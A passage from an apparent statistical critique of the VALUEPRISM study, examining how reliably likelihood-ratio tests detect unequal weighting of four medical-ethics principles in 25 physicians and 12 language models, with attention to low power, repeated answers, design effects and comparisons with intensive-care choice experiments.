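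Altman and Bland (2004), in *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence*, make the same complaint about a trial of adenoidectomy (surgical removal of the adenoids) in children with ear infections. The investigators concluded that the operation was ineffective, although their confidence interval included an 18% absolute reduction in the risk of further episodes.

### The chi-square approximation with 50 answers

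The chi-square distribution is only an approximation for a physician's 50 answers, because the proof behind it assumes a fixed number of weights and an unlimited number of answers.

The approximation can fail badly. In *The Likelihood Ratio Test in High-Dimensional Logistic Regression*, Sur, Chen and Candès (2017) simulated data with 4,000 observations and 1,200 weights, all of them truly zero, and the usual p-values were far too small. They prove that when the number of weights grows along with the number of observations, the statistic follows a chi-square distribution scaled up by a factor, which is about 1.5 at 0.3 weights per observation. Four weights for 50 answers is a ratio of 0.08, so a physician's p-value should be much less distorted.

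An older adjustment, the Bartlett correction, gives a rough size for the error by estimating how far the average statistic in a small sample exceeds the degrees of freedom. Sur and colleagues give the formula for data with no real effects. Using it, we calculate that for a decision-maker with equal weights in the 48-case design, the statistic averages about 3.09 instead of 3, and the test rejects equal weights about 5.6% of the time instead of 5%. For four weights and 50 cases, the rate is nearly 6% if the cases have similar influence on the fit and the answers are close to random.

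Bradley also judged the chi-square approximation usable for modest numbers of comparisons. He compared its significance levels with the exact ones that he and Milton Terry had published for small paired-comparison experiments. The published levels cover four items with up to eight comparisons per pair, which includes the 48-case design.

For ordinary cases, then, the approximation is a much smaller worry than low power. It matters more when a decision-maker follows the principles very consistently. With a shared weight of 3, for example, many answers are almost certain in advance, so 50 answers provide less information than they usually would. In the extreme case, some set of weights predicts every answer correctly, and the fitted weights grow without limit. Firth's method, which adds a penalty to prevent this, is a common check. When Chandak and colleagues refitted their profiles with it,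 the average Jensen–Shannon divergence from the original profiles was 0.0000093, which is negligible. They do not specify whether this average included individual physicians, whose single answers are the most prone to such problems.

A physician whose p-value is 0.045 could still end up on the other side of the threshold after a small correction. Mehta and Patel (1997), in *Exact Inference for Categorical Data*, recommend that researchers with small or unbalanced data calculate exact p-values, an approach that goes back to the statistician R. A. Fisher. For the test of equal weights, simulation can do nearly the same job:

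1. Fit one shared weight to the physician's 50 answers, and use it to calculate the probability of each option in every case.
2. Draw 10,000 artificial sets of 50 answers from those probabilities.
3. Fit both models to every set and record the test statistic.
4. Take as the p-value the proportion of artificial statistics at least as large as the physician's own.

With 10,000 sets, random error in a p-value near 0.05 is about 0.004 either way. In the 48-case design, equal weights make every answer a fair coin toss, so step 1 is unnecessary. In VALUEPRISM the true shared weight is unknown, so a careful researcher would repeat the procedure with somewhat higher and lower values to see if the result changes. Chandak and colleagues compare their statistic directly with the chi-square distribution, and their description of the test includes neither a simulated null distribution nor a power calculation.

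### What the VALUEPRISM simulation tested

The paper used a simulation to choose the softmax temperature, and readers could easily mistake it for proof that the method works for individual physicians. The average divergence between true and recovered profiles was 0.0126, with a narrow 95% interval of 0.0113 to 0.0139. The simulation had 500 artificial decision-makers in five groups of 100. A temperature of 0.262 worked best for four of the groups, and 0.233 worked best for the group with the most lopsided weights.

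This is good evidence that the fitting procedure works with 5,000 answers, 100 for each case, but a physician gives only one answer per case. Estimation error shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, so the artificial decision-makers' weights were about ten times as precise as a physician's would be.

Converting the weights to shares makes the difference in precision look even larger. In the 48-case design, a decision-maker with exactly equal weights who answers each case once will have an average fitted weight gap of about 0.73 by chance alone. At a temperature of 0.262, a gap of that size makes the largest share about 16 times the smallest. With 100 answers per case, the average gap falls to about 0.07, and the largest share is about 1.3 times the smallest. If every conflict had differences of +2 and −2, the ratio with one answer per case would be about 4 instead of 16, which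 would still look like a strong preference on a chart.

The artificial decision-makers also chose exactly as the formula assumes. The researchers calculated each one's probabilities from fixed weights and the official tags, drew the answers, and then fitted the same formula to those answers. No simulated decision-maker changed weights between an adult and a newborn, disagreed with a tag, or preferred the more active treatment for some other reason. The paper describes no separate set of decision-makers for checking the chosen temperature, so the figure of 0.0126 comes from the same 500 that the researchers used to choose it. With only one temperature to choose and so many simulated answers, this probably makes the result look only slightly better than it should.

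Another analysis in the paper gives some idea of how much less certain the physicians' profiles are. Chandak and colleagues fitted a hierarchical model, which estimates everyone's weights together and pulls each person's weights towards their group's average, more strongly when that person gave fewer answers. Switching to this model shifted the language models' profiles by an average divergence of 0.0091 and the physicians' by 0.0241, which is nearly twice the average error in the simulation.

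The simulation measured the distance between true and estimated profiles, not how often the likelihood-ratio test rejected equal weights. The researchers have released their cases and code, so anyone could rerun it with one answer per case. Simulating decision-makers with equal weights would show the test's actual false-positive rate, and simulating ones with specified unequal weights would show its power on the 50 cases that the physicians answered.

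## Choices made by language models

Low power is a problem for the language models as well as the physicians. Each model gave 500 answers, but these were ten answers to each of the same 50 cases, and the models nearly always gave the same answer to a case each time. The test therefore has much less information about the models than the number 500 suggests, and its p-values for them are too small.

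### How the researchers built the cases

Chandak and colleagues started with patient cases from the biomedical literature and labelled each with the two principles at the centre of its conflict. They gave GPT-5.2 one of these cases at random and had it write a new dilemma with the same kind of conflict in different circumstances. If the draft's similarity score with any case already in the collection was too high, they discarded it and tried another.

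GPT-5.2 then scored each draft against four checklists, for clinical plausibility, ethical tension, neutral style and the balance between the two options. It revised each draft once. In early trials the researchers had instructed it to act on every criticism, but it rewrote the cases so heavily that they lost their clinical detail. In the final procedure the criticisms were therefore only advice.

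This process produced 287 candidates, but the physicians had time to review only 110. They kept 50, editing the text of 24 (typically changing about 42% of the words) and altering the tags in 18. A second physician, who did not know what the first had changed, had to approve every case.

GPT-5.2 is also among the 12 models in the study, so it answered dilemmas that it had largely written. The physicians' edits make this less of a concern, but the paper does not test whether this overlap affected the answers.

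### How the models answered

The 12 models came from 12 companies, and the researchers collected their answers, 6,000 in all, between 11 and 16 January 2026. The instructions cast the model as an experienced physician advising a patient and required it to recommend one of the two options. The researchers set the temperature to 1.0, which means that a model picks each word at random according to its own unadjusted probabilities, so ten answers to the same case can differ. (This temperature has nothing to do with the softmax temperature of 0.262 in the value profiles.)

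The models replied in ordinary prose because the researchers worried that a fixed answer format might change the decision. The researchers then used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to classify the recommendation in each reply. A human reviewer checked 50 of these classifications and agreed with all of them. The models declined to choose in only nine of the 6,000 replies, seven of which came from Zhipu AI's GLM 4.6.

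### How consistent the answers were

Chandak and colleagues measured consistency with entropy, which is 0 when all ten answers to a case agree, 0.47 when they split nine to one, and 1 when they split five to five. The median entropy was zero for 11 of the 12 models, so each of those 11 gave the same answer all ten times on at least half of the cases. Six models did so on at least three-quarters. The typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases.

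The models were no less consistent on dilemmas that involved more principles. The average entropy was 0.24 for the 11 cases that involve two principles and 0.18 for the 18 cases that involve all four, and the overall trend could easily have arisen by chance. The models were also no less consistent on the cases that divided the physicians most.

The prompt may have caused some of this consistency because it required a choice. The researchers repeated the experiment with a prompt that only described the model as an experienced physician giving medical advice. Two of the 12 models were no longer available, but the other ten still recommended one of the options in about 99% of their replies, and all ten still had a median entropy of zero. The typical share of cases with near-unanimous answers fell only from 80% to 77%. The new prompt put less pressure on the models to choose, but it was not a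 fully open question because it still listed exactly two options.

A model might also be consistent only because it reacts to particular words in a case. To check this, the researchers paraphrased the sentences that express the values at stake, such as the patient's wishes, at five levels, changing from about a fifth of the words to all of them. They also wrote reversed versions, in which, for example, a patient who had preferred one treatment now preferred the other. Three models answered each version ten times. The flip rate is the share of answers that differ from the model's usual answer to the original case.

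| Version of the case | Average flip rate |
|---|---|
| Original wording, asked again | 3% |
| Paraphrases, at every level | below 9% |
| Reversed values | 23% |

The models' recommendations were therefore fairly stable when cases were reworded and changed more often when the values at stake changed. However, about three answers in four stayed the same after a reversal. That may be reasonable, because the rest of the case still counts, but it would also happen if the models decided largely on features outside the reversed sentences.

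Two details limit how far these results apply to the main experiment. Two of the three models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are newer versions than the ones with published profiles. The models also had to answer in a fixed format, which the researchers had avoided in the main experiment.

### The fitted profiles

The likelihood-ratio test rejected equal weights for 10 of the 12 models. The exceptions were Ernie 4.5 VL, from the Chinese company Baidu, and Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral AI. The table gives the value profiles of five of these models and of GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model. We calculated the weight gaps from the shares.

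| Model | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice | Weight gap | Equal weights rejected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.061 | 0.676 | 0.121 | 0.142 | 0.63 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.205 | 0.218 | 0.526 | 0.051 | 0.61 | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.312 | 0.355 | 0.222 | 0.111 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Ernie 4.5 VL | 0.173 | 0.270 | 0.160 | 0.397 | 0.24 | No |
| Mistral Large | 0.221 | 0.327 | 0.211 | 0.241 | 0.11 | No |
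| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.120 | 0.687 | 0.133 | 0.059 | 0.64 | Not reported |

Beneficence makes up most of GPT-5.2's profile, and autonomy makes up very little. In Claude Opus 4.5's profile, nonmaleficence has the most weight and justice the least. Gemini 3 Pro's profile is more even, with slightly more weight on beneficence than on autonomy. Mistral Large's profile is the closest to equal weights for all four principles.

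These differences look less dramatic when expressed as gaps between weights. GPT-5.2's fitted weights for beneficence and autonomy differ by 0.63. This implies that the model would choose the option favored by beneficence about 65% of the time when that option differs from the other by +1 on beneficence and −1 on autonomy, and about 78% of the time when the differences are +2 and −2. Gemini 3 Pro would choose the option favored by its highest-weighted principle over the one favored by its lowest in about 58% of conflicts with differences of +1 and −1.

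Models with "committed" priorities may also differ very little from models without them. The test rejected equal weights for Perplexity's Sonar Pro, whose gap is 0.29, but not for Ernie, whose gap is 0.24. That difference is too small to mean much.

In July 2026, Chandak and colleagues gave the same 50 cases and the original prompt to GPT-5.6 Sol. It was more consistent than GPT-5.2, giving near-unanimous answers in 92% of cases, compared with 80% for the older model. Beneficence kept about the same share, but autonomy's roughly doubled and justice fell from second place to last. The majority recommendation changed in only 6 of the 50 cases. The researchers conclude that a profile describes one version of a model. The rerun also suggests that different recommendations in a few cases can reorder the principles below first place, which would make the choice of cases important.

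### Ten answers are not ten decisions

The likelihood-ratio test assumes that a model's ten answers to a case are independent draws with the same probability, and that the value differences and the weights determine this probability. If a model had a 70% chance of recommending a psychiatric hold, we would expect about seven holds and three discharges. Instead, the models usually give the same answer all ten times, and the test counts each repetition as new evidence about the weights.

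When the model makes the same 48 choices as the invented doctor but repeats each one ten times, the statistic rises from 6.28 to 62.8. The p-value falls from about 0.10 to far below one in a million, although no new case has been examined.

The repeated answers show that the test's assumption is wrong. The language model gave the same answer every time in all 48 cases. Under the fitted weights, autonomy has a 75% chance of winning each of its conflicts, and ten independent answers at that probability would all agree only about 6% of the time. At 50%, they would almost never all agree. The model's answers must therefore depend on details of each case that the tags do not record, such as the patient's age or prognosis. Statisticians call this extra variation between cases overdispersion, and the binomial model behind the test does not account for it.

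GPT-5.2's real answers show signs of the same problem. In any case whose value differences sum to zero, its fitted weights give neither option more than a 79% chance. At that probability, at least nine of ten independent answers would match about 36% of the time, but GPT-5.2 gave at least nine matching answers in 80% of all cases. The comparison is rough because a value profile omits the common size of the weights. If that size is large, the formula could predict near-unanimous answers in cases whose differences don't sum to zero.

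Repeated answers can cause frequent false rejections. A model that tosses a coin once for each case and gives the resulting answer ten times has four equal weights of zero, like the coin-tosser described earlier. We calculate that the test would still reject equal weights for this model about 85% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. In the study, the test rejected equal weights for 10 of 12 models, or 83%.

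Because those two figures are similar, the number of rejections alone is very weak evidence that the models weight principles unequally. A group of highly consistent models could produce about ten rejections in twelve even if none of them had unequal weights. The models do not appear to answer at random, however, since any two of them favoured the same option in 60% to 92% of cases, and independent coin tosses would agree in about half.

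### How much 500 answers are worth

Survey researchers have a standard correction for this problem, called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of answers per case, and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same case. The design effect is the factor by which clustering increases the variance of an estimate. If each case has ten identical answers, m is 10 and ρ is 1, so the design effect is 10 and 500 answers give only as much precision as 50 independent ones.

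In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested predictions based on this correction using real evaluations of language models. One evaluation used arithmetic problems written from templates, where problems from the same template differ only in details. Across repeated draws, a model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when the 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates, with ten problems from each. The simple formula predicted too small an increase, mainly because it did not account for the limited supply of templates. Once Qiu allowed for how the problems were drawn, the predicted increase was very close to the observed one.

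We can roughly estimate the design effect for VALUEPRISM. The entropy of the ten answers averaged about 0.21 across all models and cases, so the variance of answers within a case was at most about 0.059. If the fitted weights typically give the favoured option a 70% chance, they predict a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The correlation ρ that the tags don't explain is then at least 1 − 0.059/0.21 = 0.72, and the design effect is at least 7.5.

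The next table repeats the calculation for other probabilities. Its last column approximates how often the test would reject equal weights for a model that does weight the principles equally.

| Typical fitted chance of the favoured option | Design effect | Independent answers that 500 are worth | False rejections at the 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.8 | 64 | 80% |
| 70% | 7.5 | 67 | 79% |
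| 85% | 5.8 | 86 | 72% |
| 90% | 4.1 | 123 | 59% |

These figures describe an average model, and some models will do better or worse. If the fitted weights predicted nearly every answer with about 95% confidence, the formula would predict unanimous answers and the problem would largely disappear. That is unlikely for cases where the principles are closely balanced, because the gaps between the weights are modest, but only a new fit to each model's answers could settle the question.

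Using all 500 answers is reasonable if the aim is only to describe how a model responds to these 50 cases, since ten answers per case do so very precisely. Chandak and colleagues describe a model's profile as "effectively deterministic", and asking the same questions again would produce almost the same profile. However, people who read that a model gives little weight to autonomy will expect it to behave that way with other patients. To support that expectation, the analysis has to allow for the possibility that another 50 dilemmas would have given a different profile.

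The objection is to the strength of the evidence, and many of the models could well weight the principles unequally.

### Counting cases instead of answers

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends averaging a model's answers to each question and then calculating the uncertainty from the variation between questions. Pooling all the answers is wrong because answers to the same question are not independent. Repetition averages out variation in a model's answers to the same question, but it cannot reduce the uncertainty from having a limited set of questions. In Miller's worked example, where questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, ten answers per question reduce the variance by 60%, and unlimited repetition would reduce it by at most two-thirds. Repetition does not reduce the variance at all if the model always gives the same answer to a given question.

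The simplest way to apply this advice to VALUEPRISM is to take each model's majority recommendation and fit the weights to 50 decisions, as for a physician. In the 48-case example, this brings the statistic back from 62.8 to 6.28. However, this method treats a six-to-four split the same as a unanimous answer, and it needs a rule for ties.

A researcher can avoid this by entering the proportion of answers for option 1 and giving each case the weight of a single answer. That divides the original statistic by ten, so a model's original statistic would have to exceed 78.1, instead of 7.81, for the researcher to reject equal weights. This is slightly too strict for models whose answers vary, because their repeated answers contain some extra information.

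A correction for overdispersion adapts to the amount of variation in the data:

1. Fit four separate weights to all the answers.
2. For each case, take the difference between the observed and predicted number of answers for option 1, square it, and divide by the variance that the binomial model predicts.
3. Add up the results and divide by the number of cases minus the number of weights the data can estimate.
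4. Divide the test statistic by this dispersion factor.

If the answers are independent, the factor is close to 1 and the statistic hardly changes. In the 48-case example with ten identical answers, the sum is 480. The data allow estimates of only three differences between weights, so the factor is 480/(48 − 3) = 10.7 and the corrected statistic is 5.9. Allowing for uncertainty in the factor gives a p-value of about 0.13, close to the 0.10 for the doctor who answered once.

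The third remedy is to resample by case. A researcher draws 50 cases at random from the original 50, allowing repeats, keeps all ten answers with each case, and fits the weights again. After thousands of rounds, the spread of the fitted weights shows how much they depend on which cases happened to be in the set. *evalci*, a Python library for comparing language models, similarly treats repeated answers to one item as a cluster. According to the 2026 paper of the same name, such clustering can make standard errors more than three times as large. That figure comes from Miller, who found it for reading questions that shared a passage of text, not for repeated answers to the same question.

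Resampling can also be unreliable with small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated evaluations with up to 100 questions and checked how often various intervals contained the true score. When questions were clustered, the usual intervals were too narrow, including those from resampling and from clustered standard errors. Only a Bayesian model that gave each cluster its own probability of success gave reliable intervals at every sample size they tried.

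Qiu's results are more encouraging for a set of 50 cases. Resampling whole templates gave 95% intervals that contained the true score 97% of the time with 50 templates and 85% of the time with ten. Both papers studied average scores, though, and estimating four weights from 50 cases is harder. Using more than one method and checking whether the results agree would be sensible.

Chandak and colleagues already enter each model's data as one row per case and calculate robust standard errors, which can allow for extra variation between rows. The likelihood-ratio test does not use these standard errors, but a Wald test could, by comparing the differences between weights with their estimated uncertainty. Their hierarchical model adjusts for each case, but all the language models share that adjustment. The adjustment therefore cannot account for one language model's unusual reaction to a case, and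 that model's ten answers still count as independent. Adding a separate adjustment for each language model in each case would fix this.

Even 50 may slightly overstate the number of independent cases. The researchers drew the source case for each dilemma at random, so two dilemmas could have come from the same source. The similarity check would exclude close copies, but it might not exclude two dilemmas with the same conflict in different settings.

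### Which results might survive

The physicians answered each case once, so their results give a rough idea of how large a gap 50 decisions can detect. The smallest gap at which the test rejected equal weights for a physician was 0.51. Four of the ten models with rejections (GPT-5.2, Qwen 3 Max, Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2) have larger gaps, from 0.56 to 0.63. Their rejections have a reasonable chance of remaining after a correction, but this is not certain, because the test did not reject equal weights for one physician with a gap of 0.63. The other six models have gaps of 0.29 to 0.44, and we would expect most of their rejections to disappear.

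Even with a corrected test, the two exceptions would not be good evidence for equal weights. Suppose the difference between two of Mistral Large's weights has a standard error of 0.25, the value in the 48-case design if every conflict has differences of +2 and −2 and the model repeats each answer ten times. Its weight for beneficence is 0.11 above its weight for nonmaleficence, so the 95% interval for that difference would run from about −0.4 to +0.6. Mistral Large could weight the two principles equally, or favour beneficence by almost as much as the largest gap estimated for GPT-5.2.

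Nobody appears to have published a corrected test yet. One would take little work, since the raw answers and the code are public and the original statistical analysis ran on an ordinary laptop.

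## Choices made by clinicians

The physicians in the VALUEPRISM study answered each case only once, so repeated answers are not a problem and the test's false-positive rate should be close to the intended 5%. The test rejected equal weights for 11 of the 25 physicians. The results for the other 14 are much harder to interpret because the test still has low power.

### The physician panel

Chandak and colleagues recruited US physicians, mostly at academic medical centers, by contacting them directly. Because this is a convenience sample, it may not represent US physicians in general. The participants ranged from third-year residents to emeritus professors, in fields including surgery, pediatrics, oncology and palliative care. The researchers did not ask the physicians whether they had formal training in ethics.

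The survey took about an hour and was unpaid. Each physician saw the 50 cases in a random order, with no time limit and no access to anyone else's answers. Physicians willing to take part may have firmer views on ethical dilemmas than their colleagues, but that is only a guess.

The physicians disagreed a great deal. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option won more than 70% of the votes, and the median entropy of 0.855 corresponds to a split of 18 to 7. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at the level expected by chance and 1 when everyone agrees, was 0.244. If option 1 and option 2 each received about half of all the votes, two randomly chosen physicians would agree on about 62% of cases. Individual pairs agreed on 38% to 82% of cases.

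Disagreement on this scale does not show that anyone's weights are unequal. The imaginary decision-maker who gave each of the four principles a weight of 0.5 chose the psychiatric hold 38% of the time, so a panel of such people would also split on that case.

### Reading 25 tests together

In the May 2026 version of the paper, the test rejected equal weights for 10 of 20 physicians. The later result of 11 of 25 isn't an independent replication, because 17 physicians were in both panels.

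A single rejection could easily be a false positive, but 11 false positives would be very unlikely. If all 25 physicians had equal weights, we would expect about 1.25 rejections at a 5% false-positive rate, and the probability of 11 or more would be about one in a hundred million. With so few answers, the true rate might be 6%, but the probability would still be only about seven in a hundred million.

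In *Bayesian inference of population prevalence*, Ince, Paton and colleagues (2021) use the same calculation for experiments in psychology and brain imaging. In one of their simulations, the average effect across people was zero, but 32 of 50 participants had individually significant results, some in each direction. A test of the average found no significant effect, while the count of individual results was overwhelming evidence against the "global null", the hypothesis that nobody in the population has the effect.

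The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, but the physicians all answered the same cases. If a frightening prognosis pushed most of them towards the option that happens to favour autonomy in several cases, many of them would seem to lean towards autonomy together. In the worst case, all of the panel's agreement comes from features like this that have nothing to do with the tags. We estimate that the probability of 11 or more rejections would then rise from one in a hundred million to a few in ten thousand, which is still small enough to reject the hypothesis that all 25 physicians weight the principles equally.

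Rejecting the global null establishes only that at least one physician has unequal weights. To estimate how many do, we can split the panel into physicians with uniform and non-uniform priorities:

rejection rate = 0.05 × uniform share + power × non-uniform share

Here, power means the average power of the test for the physicians whose weights are unequal. Ince and colleagues give this equation in a more general form, with the test's false-positive rate in place of 0.05. Since the two shares add up to one, we can rearrange it:

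non-uniform share = (rejection rate − 0.05) / (power − 0.05)

The observed rejection rate is 11/25, or 44%. The table shows what this implies at different levels of power, ignoring sampling error.

| Average power | Non-uniform share | Non-uniform physicians out of 25 | Non-uniform physicians among the 14 non-rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44% | 100% | 25 | 14 |
| 54% | 80% | about 20 | about 9 |
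| 70% | 60% | 15 | 4 or 5 |
| 80% | 52% | 13 | about 3 |
| 100% | 41% | about 10 | 0 |

If the test's average power is 44%, we would expect 11 rejections from a panel in which all 25 physicians weight the principles unequally, and the 14 non-rejections would all be misses. If the test never misses, those 14 physicians weight the principles equally. The number of rejections is consistent with either case.

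We don't know the average power, because it depends on the physicians' true weights. For the imaginary doctor who favors autonomy, we estimated earlier that the power was between 25% and 73%, so an average of 44% is quite plausible. The average could even be lower. If every physician had unequal weights and the average power were 35%, we would still see 11 or more rejections about 23% of the time.

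As a group, the 11 rejections are fairly reliable. Even if 15 of the physicians weighted the principles equally, we would expect the test to wrongly reject equal weighting for fewer than one of them.

Ince and colleagues avoid guessing the power by estimating only the share of people for whom this particular test would give a true positive. This is equivalent to setting the power to 100%, which gives an estimate of 41% here. Using their method, we calculate a 96% interval of roughly 22% to 62%. They describe the resulting estimate as a conservative lower bound on the share of people who have the effect, since an imperfect test misses some of them. The interval assumes a random sample, so it can't be applied to American physicians in general.

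The lower end of the interval for this estimate is only about 22%, and it would have to be above 50% to show that unequal weights are typical. *Within-participant statistics for cognitive science* describes a test of the "majority null", the hypothesis that fewer than half the population show the effect. With 11 rejections out of 25, the test does not reject this hypothesis. The article also suggests applying the method to neural networks, but the method requires a controlled false-positive rate, which the tests of language models lack because of repeated answers.

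Dividing physicians into those with uniform and non-uniform weights is artificial. A physician whose largest and smallest weights differ by 0.05 counts as non-uniform, yet the test would reject equal weights for her only slightly more than 5% of the time. If nobody's weights are exactly equal, the non-uniform share is 100%, and the 44% is the test's average power across the panel. It would be more useful to know how large the gaps between weights are, but a count of rejections gives little information about their size.

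### What the pooled votes can show

Chandak and colleagues also added up the 25 physicians' votes on each case and fitted one set of weights to the totals. The test rejected equal weights for these totals. This result applies to the panel's combined recommendations and can differ from the individual results in either direction.

Suppose all 25 physicians answer the 48 invented cases described earlier, and each sides with autonomy in 60% of the conflicts that involve it. The test has 11% power for a single physician, so we would expect it to reject equal weights for only two or three of the 25. If their answers are independent, pooling them multiplies the noncentrality by 25, from 0.97 to about 24, and raises the power to detect this shared preference to 99%.

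If 12 physicians sided with autonomy 82% of the time, another 12 sided against it 82% of the time, and one was evenly balanced, the individual tests would reject equal weights for about 19 of the 25. But the pooled votes would split almost evenly in every case, so the pooled test would hardly ever reject. A rejection by the pooled test therefore doesn't mean that most physicians have unequal weights, nor would a non-rejection have meant that they were balanced.

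Autonomy is well ahead in the pooled profile, with a share of 0.437, compared with 0.286 for beneficence, 0.148 for nonmaleficence and 0.129 for justice. In the individual profiles, autonomy has the largest share for 12 physicians, beneficence for 11, and nonmaleficence and justice for one each. Many of these individual rankings are uncertain, but the pooled profile clearly does not describe a typical physician.

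The pooled test also has the language models' problem, in a milder form, because it treats 1,250 votes as independent when votes on the same case tend to agree for reasons the tags may not capture. Fleiss' kappa gives a rough upper limit for this correlation, so the design effect is at most about 1 + 24 × 0.244 = 6.9. The votes therefore carry at least as much information as about 180 independent answers.

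The pooled weight gap is 0.32. The smallest gap at which the test rejected equal weights for an individual physician was 0.51, with 50 answers. Since estimation error shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, the comparable gap with 180 answers would be about 0.27. After a correction for correlation, the pooled result would probably be close to the threshold if the correlation is as high as kappa allows, and more secure if it is lower.

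### Similar gaps and opposite verdicts

The published profiles make it possible to compare individual physicians with language models. We calculated the weight gaps in this table from the shares.

| Decision-maker | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice | Weight gap | Answers | Equal weights rejected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician P23 | 0.507 | 0.164 | 0.284 | 0.045 | 0.63 | 50 | No |
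| Physician P01 | 0.351 | 0.410 | 0.037 | 0.202 | 0.63 | 50 | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.061 | 0.676 | 0.121 | 0.142 | 0.63 | 500 | Yes |
| Physician P07 | 0.326 | 0.181 | 0.087 | 0.406 | 0.40 | 50 | No |
| DeepSeek Chat | 0.286 | 0.158 | 0.111 | 0.445 | 0.36 | 500 | Yes |

Physician P07 and DeepSeek Chat have nearly the same profile. Both give justice the largest share, followed by autonomy, beneficence and nonmaleficence. The gap between principles is slightly larger for the physician, but the test rejected equal weights only for DeepSeek Chat, probably because DeepSeek Chat answered each case ten times and the test counted every answer. GPT-5.2 and physician P23 also have the same gap but opposite test results.

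Repeated answers can't explain the difference between P23 and P01, since both answered 50 times. P23's gap is between autonomy and justice, which conflict in 17 of the cases, while P01's is between beneficence and nonmaleficence, which conflict in 22. The two principles in the middle of each physician's ranking also affect the result. Both physicians could also be close to the threshold, in which case a change in one or two answers might have reversed either verdict.

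Noise widens the estimated gap, because the largest and smallest of four uncertain estimates are usually further apart than the true weights. The gap therefore doesn't establish that P23 has committed priorities that the test missed. If P23's weights have the standard error of 0.25 that we used for Mistral Large, the 95% interval for the difference between autonomy and justice runs from about 0.1 to 1.1. Even this interval makes the difference look too certain, because autonomy and justice are the pair that happened to end up furthest apart.

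The same caution applies to the other non-rejections. For these 14 physicians, the estimated gaps range from 0.16 to 0.63 and average 0.34. In the 48-case design with differences of +2 and −2, a decision-maker with exactly equal weights would have an average estimated gap of about 0.37, so noise alone could produce gaps of this size. But they are weak evidence for equal weights, because the test had already removed 11 physicians with larger gaps, from 0.51 to 1.08. Those who remained would have had fairly small estimated gaps whether or not their weights were equal.

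### How far the models are from the physicians

Chandak and colleagues also ask whether each model's priorities fall within the range found among physicians. They measure the Jensen–Shannon divergence between each model's value profile and the pooled physician profile, and compare it with the same measure for individual physicians.

To get those distances, they drew 25 physicians at random from the panel, allowing repeats. They then left out each physician in turn, fitted a pooled profile to the others, and measured the distance between that profile and the physician left out. Including a physician's own votes in the pool would have made the distance too small. They repeated this procedure 10,000 times, producing 250,000 distances with a median of 0.053 and a 95th percentile of 0.147.

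Four of the 12 models were beyond the 95th percentile.

| Model | Distance from pooled physicians | Autonomy share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.176 | 6.1% |
| Grok 4 | 0.167 | 8.1% |
| Sonar Pro | 0.150 | 12.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.149 | 6.9% |

The pooled physicians' share for autonomy was 43.7%, and all four models gave it far less weight, which is a reasonable cause for concern about a tool that advises patients. But a low share for autonomy doesn't by itself put a model outside the range. Zhipu AI's GLM 4.6 has a share of 11.1%, lower than Sonar Pro's, and a distance of only 0.108.

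The cut-off is uncertain. The 95% intervals for all four models extend below it, and they account only for uncertainty about the pooled profile, not about the model's own profile. A change of version can also move a model across the cut-off. GPT-5.6 Sol, the later OpenAI model, is just below it, with a distance of 0.141. However, the physicians answered each case only once, so their profiles are noisy. This noise increases their distances and makes it easier for a model to pass. The paper's hierarchical model reduces the noise and places more of the language models outside the physicians' range.

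These distances don't test whether a model weights the principles equally, because they are measured from the physicians' profile and not from four shares of 0.25. A decision-maker can fall within the physicians' range with exactly equal weights or very unequal ones. By our calculation, a model with four equal shares would be about 0.043 from the pooled physicians, which is closer than the typical physician and almost the same distance as Mistral Large. Physician P04, who gives autonomy a share of 0.792, is about 0.137 from the full pooled profile, which is also below the cut-off.

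Gemini 3 Pro is the closest of the 12 models to the physicians, at a distance of 0.016, although the test rejected equal weights for it. The test did not reject equal weights for Ernie 4.5 VL, which is much further from the physicians, at 0.095.

The researchers also compared the variety within each group. They measured the average distance between pairs of language models and between pairs of physicians, and found no significant difference. The May version presents this under a heading that calls the models "as diverse as the physician population", but the confidence interval is also compatible with a large difference. The average distance was 0.092 for the models and 0.109 for the physicians, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference from −0.068 to +0.033. At the lower end, the models would have less than half the physicians' diversity. Noise in the physicians' profiles also complicates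 the comparison, because it makes the physicians look more varied than they are.

### Choice experiments with more clinicians

Health researchers often use choice experiments to estimate what drives clinicians' decisions. Participants choose between invented patients whose characteristics vary systematically. In these studies, many clinicians usually answer a few questions each, whereas in VALUEPRISM a few clinicians answer many.

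Bassford, Krucien and colleagues (2019), in *U.K. Intensivists' Preferences for Patient Admission to ICU*, surveyed 303 senior intensive-care doctors from at least 48 British hospitals. In each of 12 main tasks, the doctors considered two hypothetical patients, said whether they would admit each one to intensive care, and then chose which should have priority. The patients varied on eight factors, including age, the family's views, how severe their other illnesses were, and how ill they looked to the junior doctor who assessed them. The researchers chose these factors based on earlier studies and on watching and interviewing doctors at work.

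The researchers calculated each factor's relative importance from how much the estimated preference for admission changed across the factor's range. The percentages for the eight factors add up to 100, so equal weights would give each factor 12.5%. Across all the doctors, age counted for 23.9%, the family's views for 19.9% and the severity of other illnesses for 17.9%. The severity of the acute illness counted for only 7.5%. The odds of admission were about 12 times as high for a 39-year-old as for an 89-year-old.

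Twelve tasks are too few to estimate reliably how one doctor weights eight factors. The researchers instead used a latent class model, which looks for groups of doctors with similar patterns of choices, and found four groups, each with its own estimated weights.

| Pattern | Share of doctors |
|---|---|
| Age matters more than other factors | 31.0% |
| Age dominates | 33.2% |
| All factors have similar importance ("holistic") | 17.4% |
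| The family's views dominate | 18.4% |

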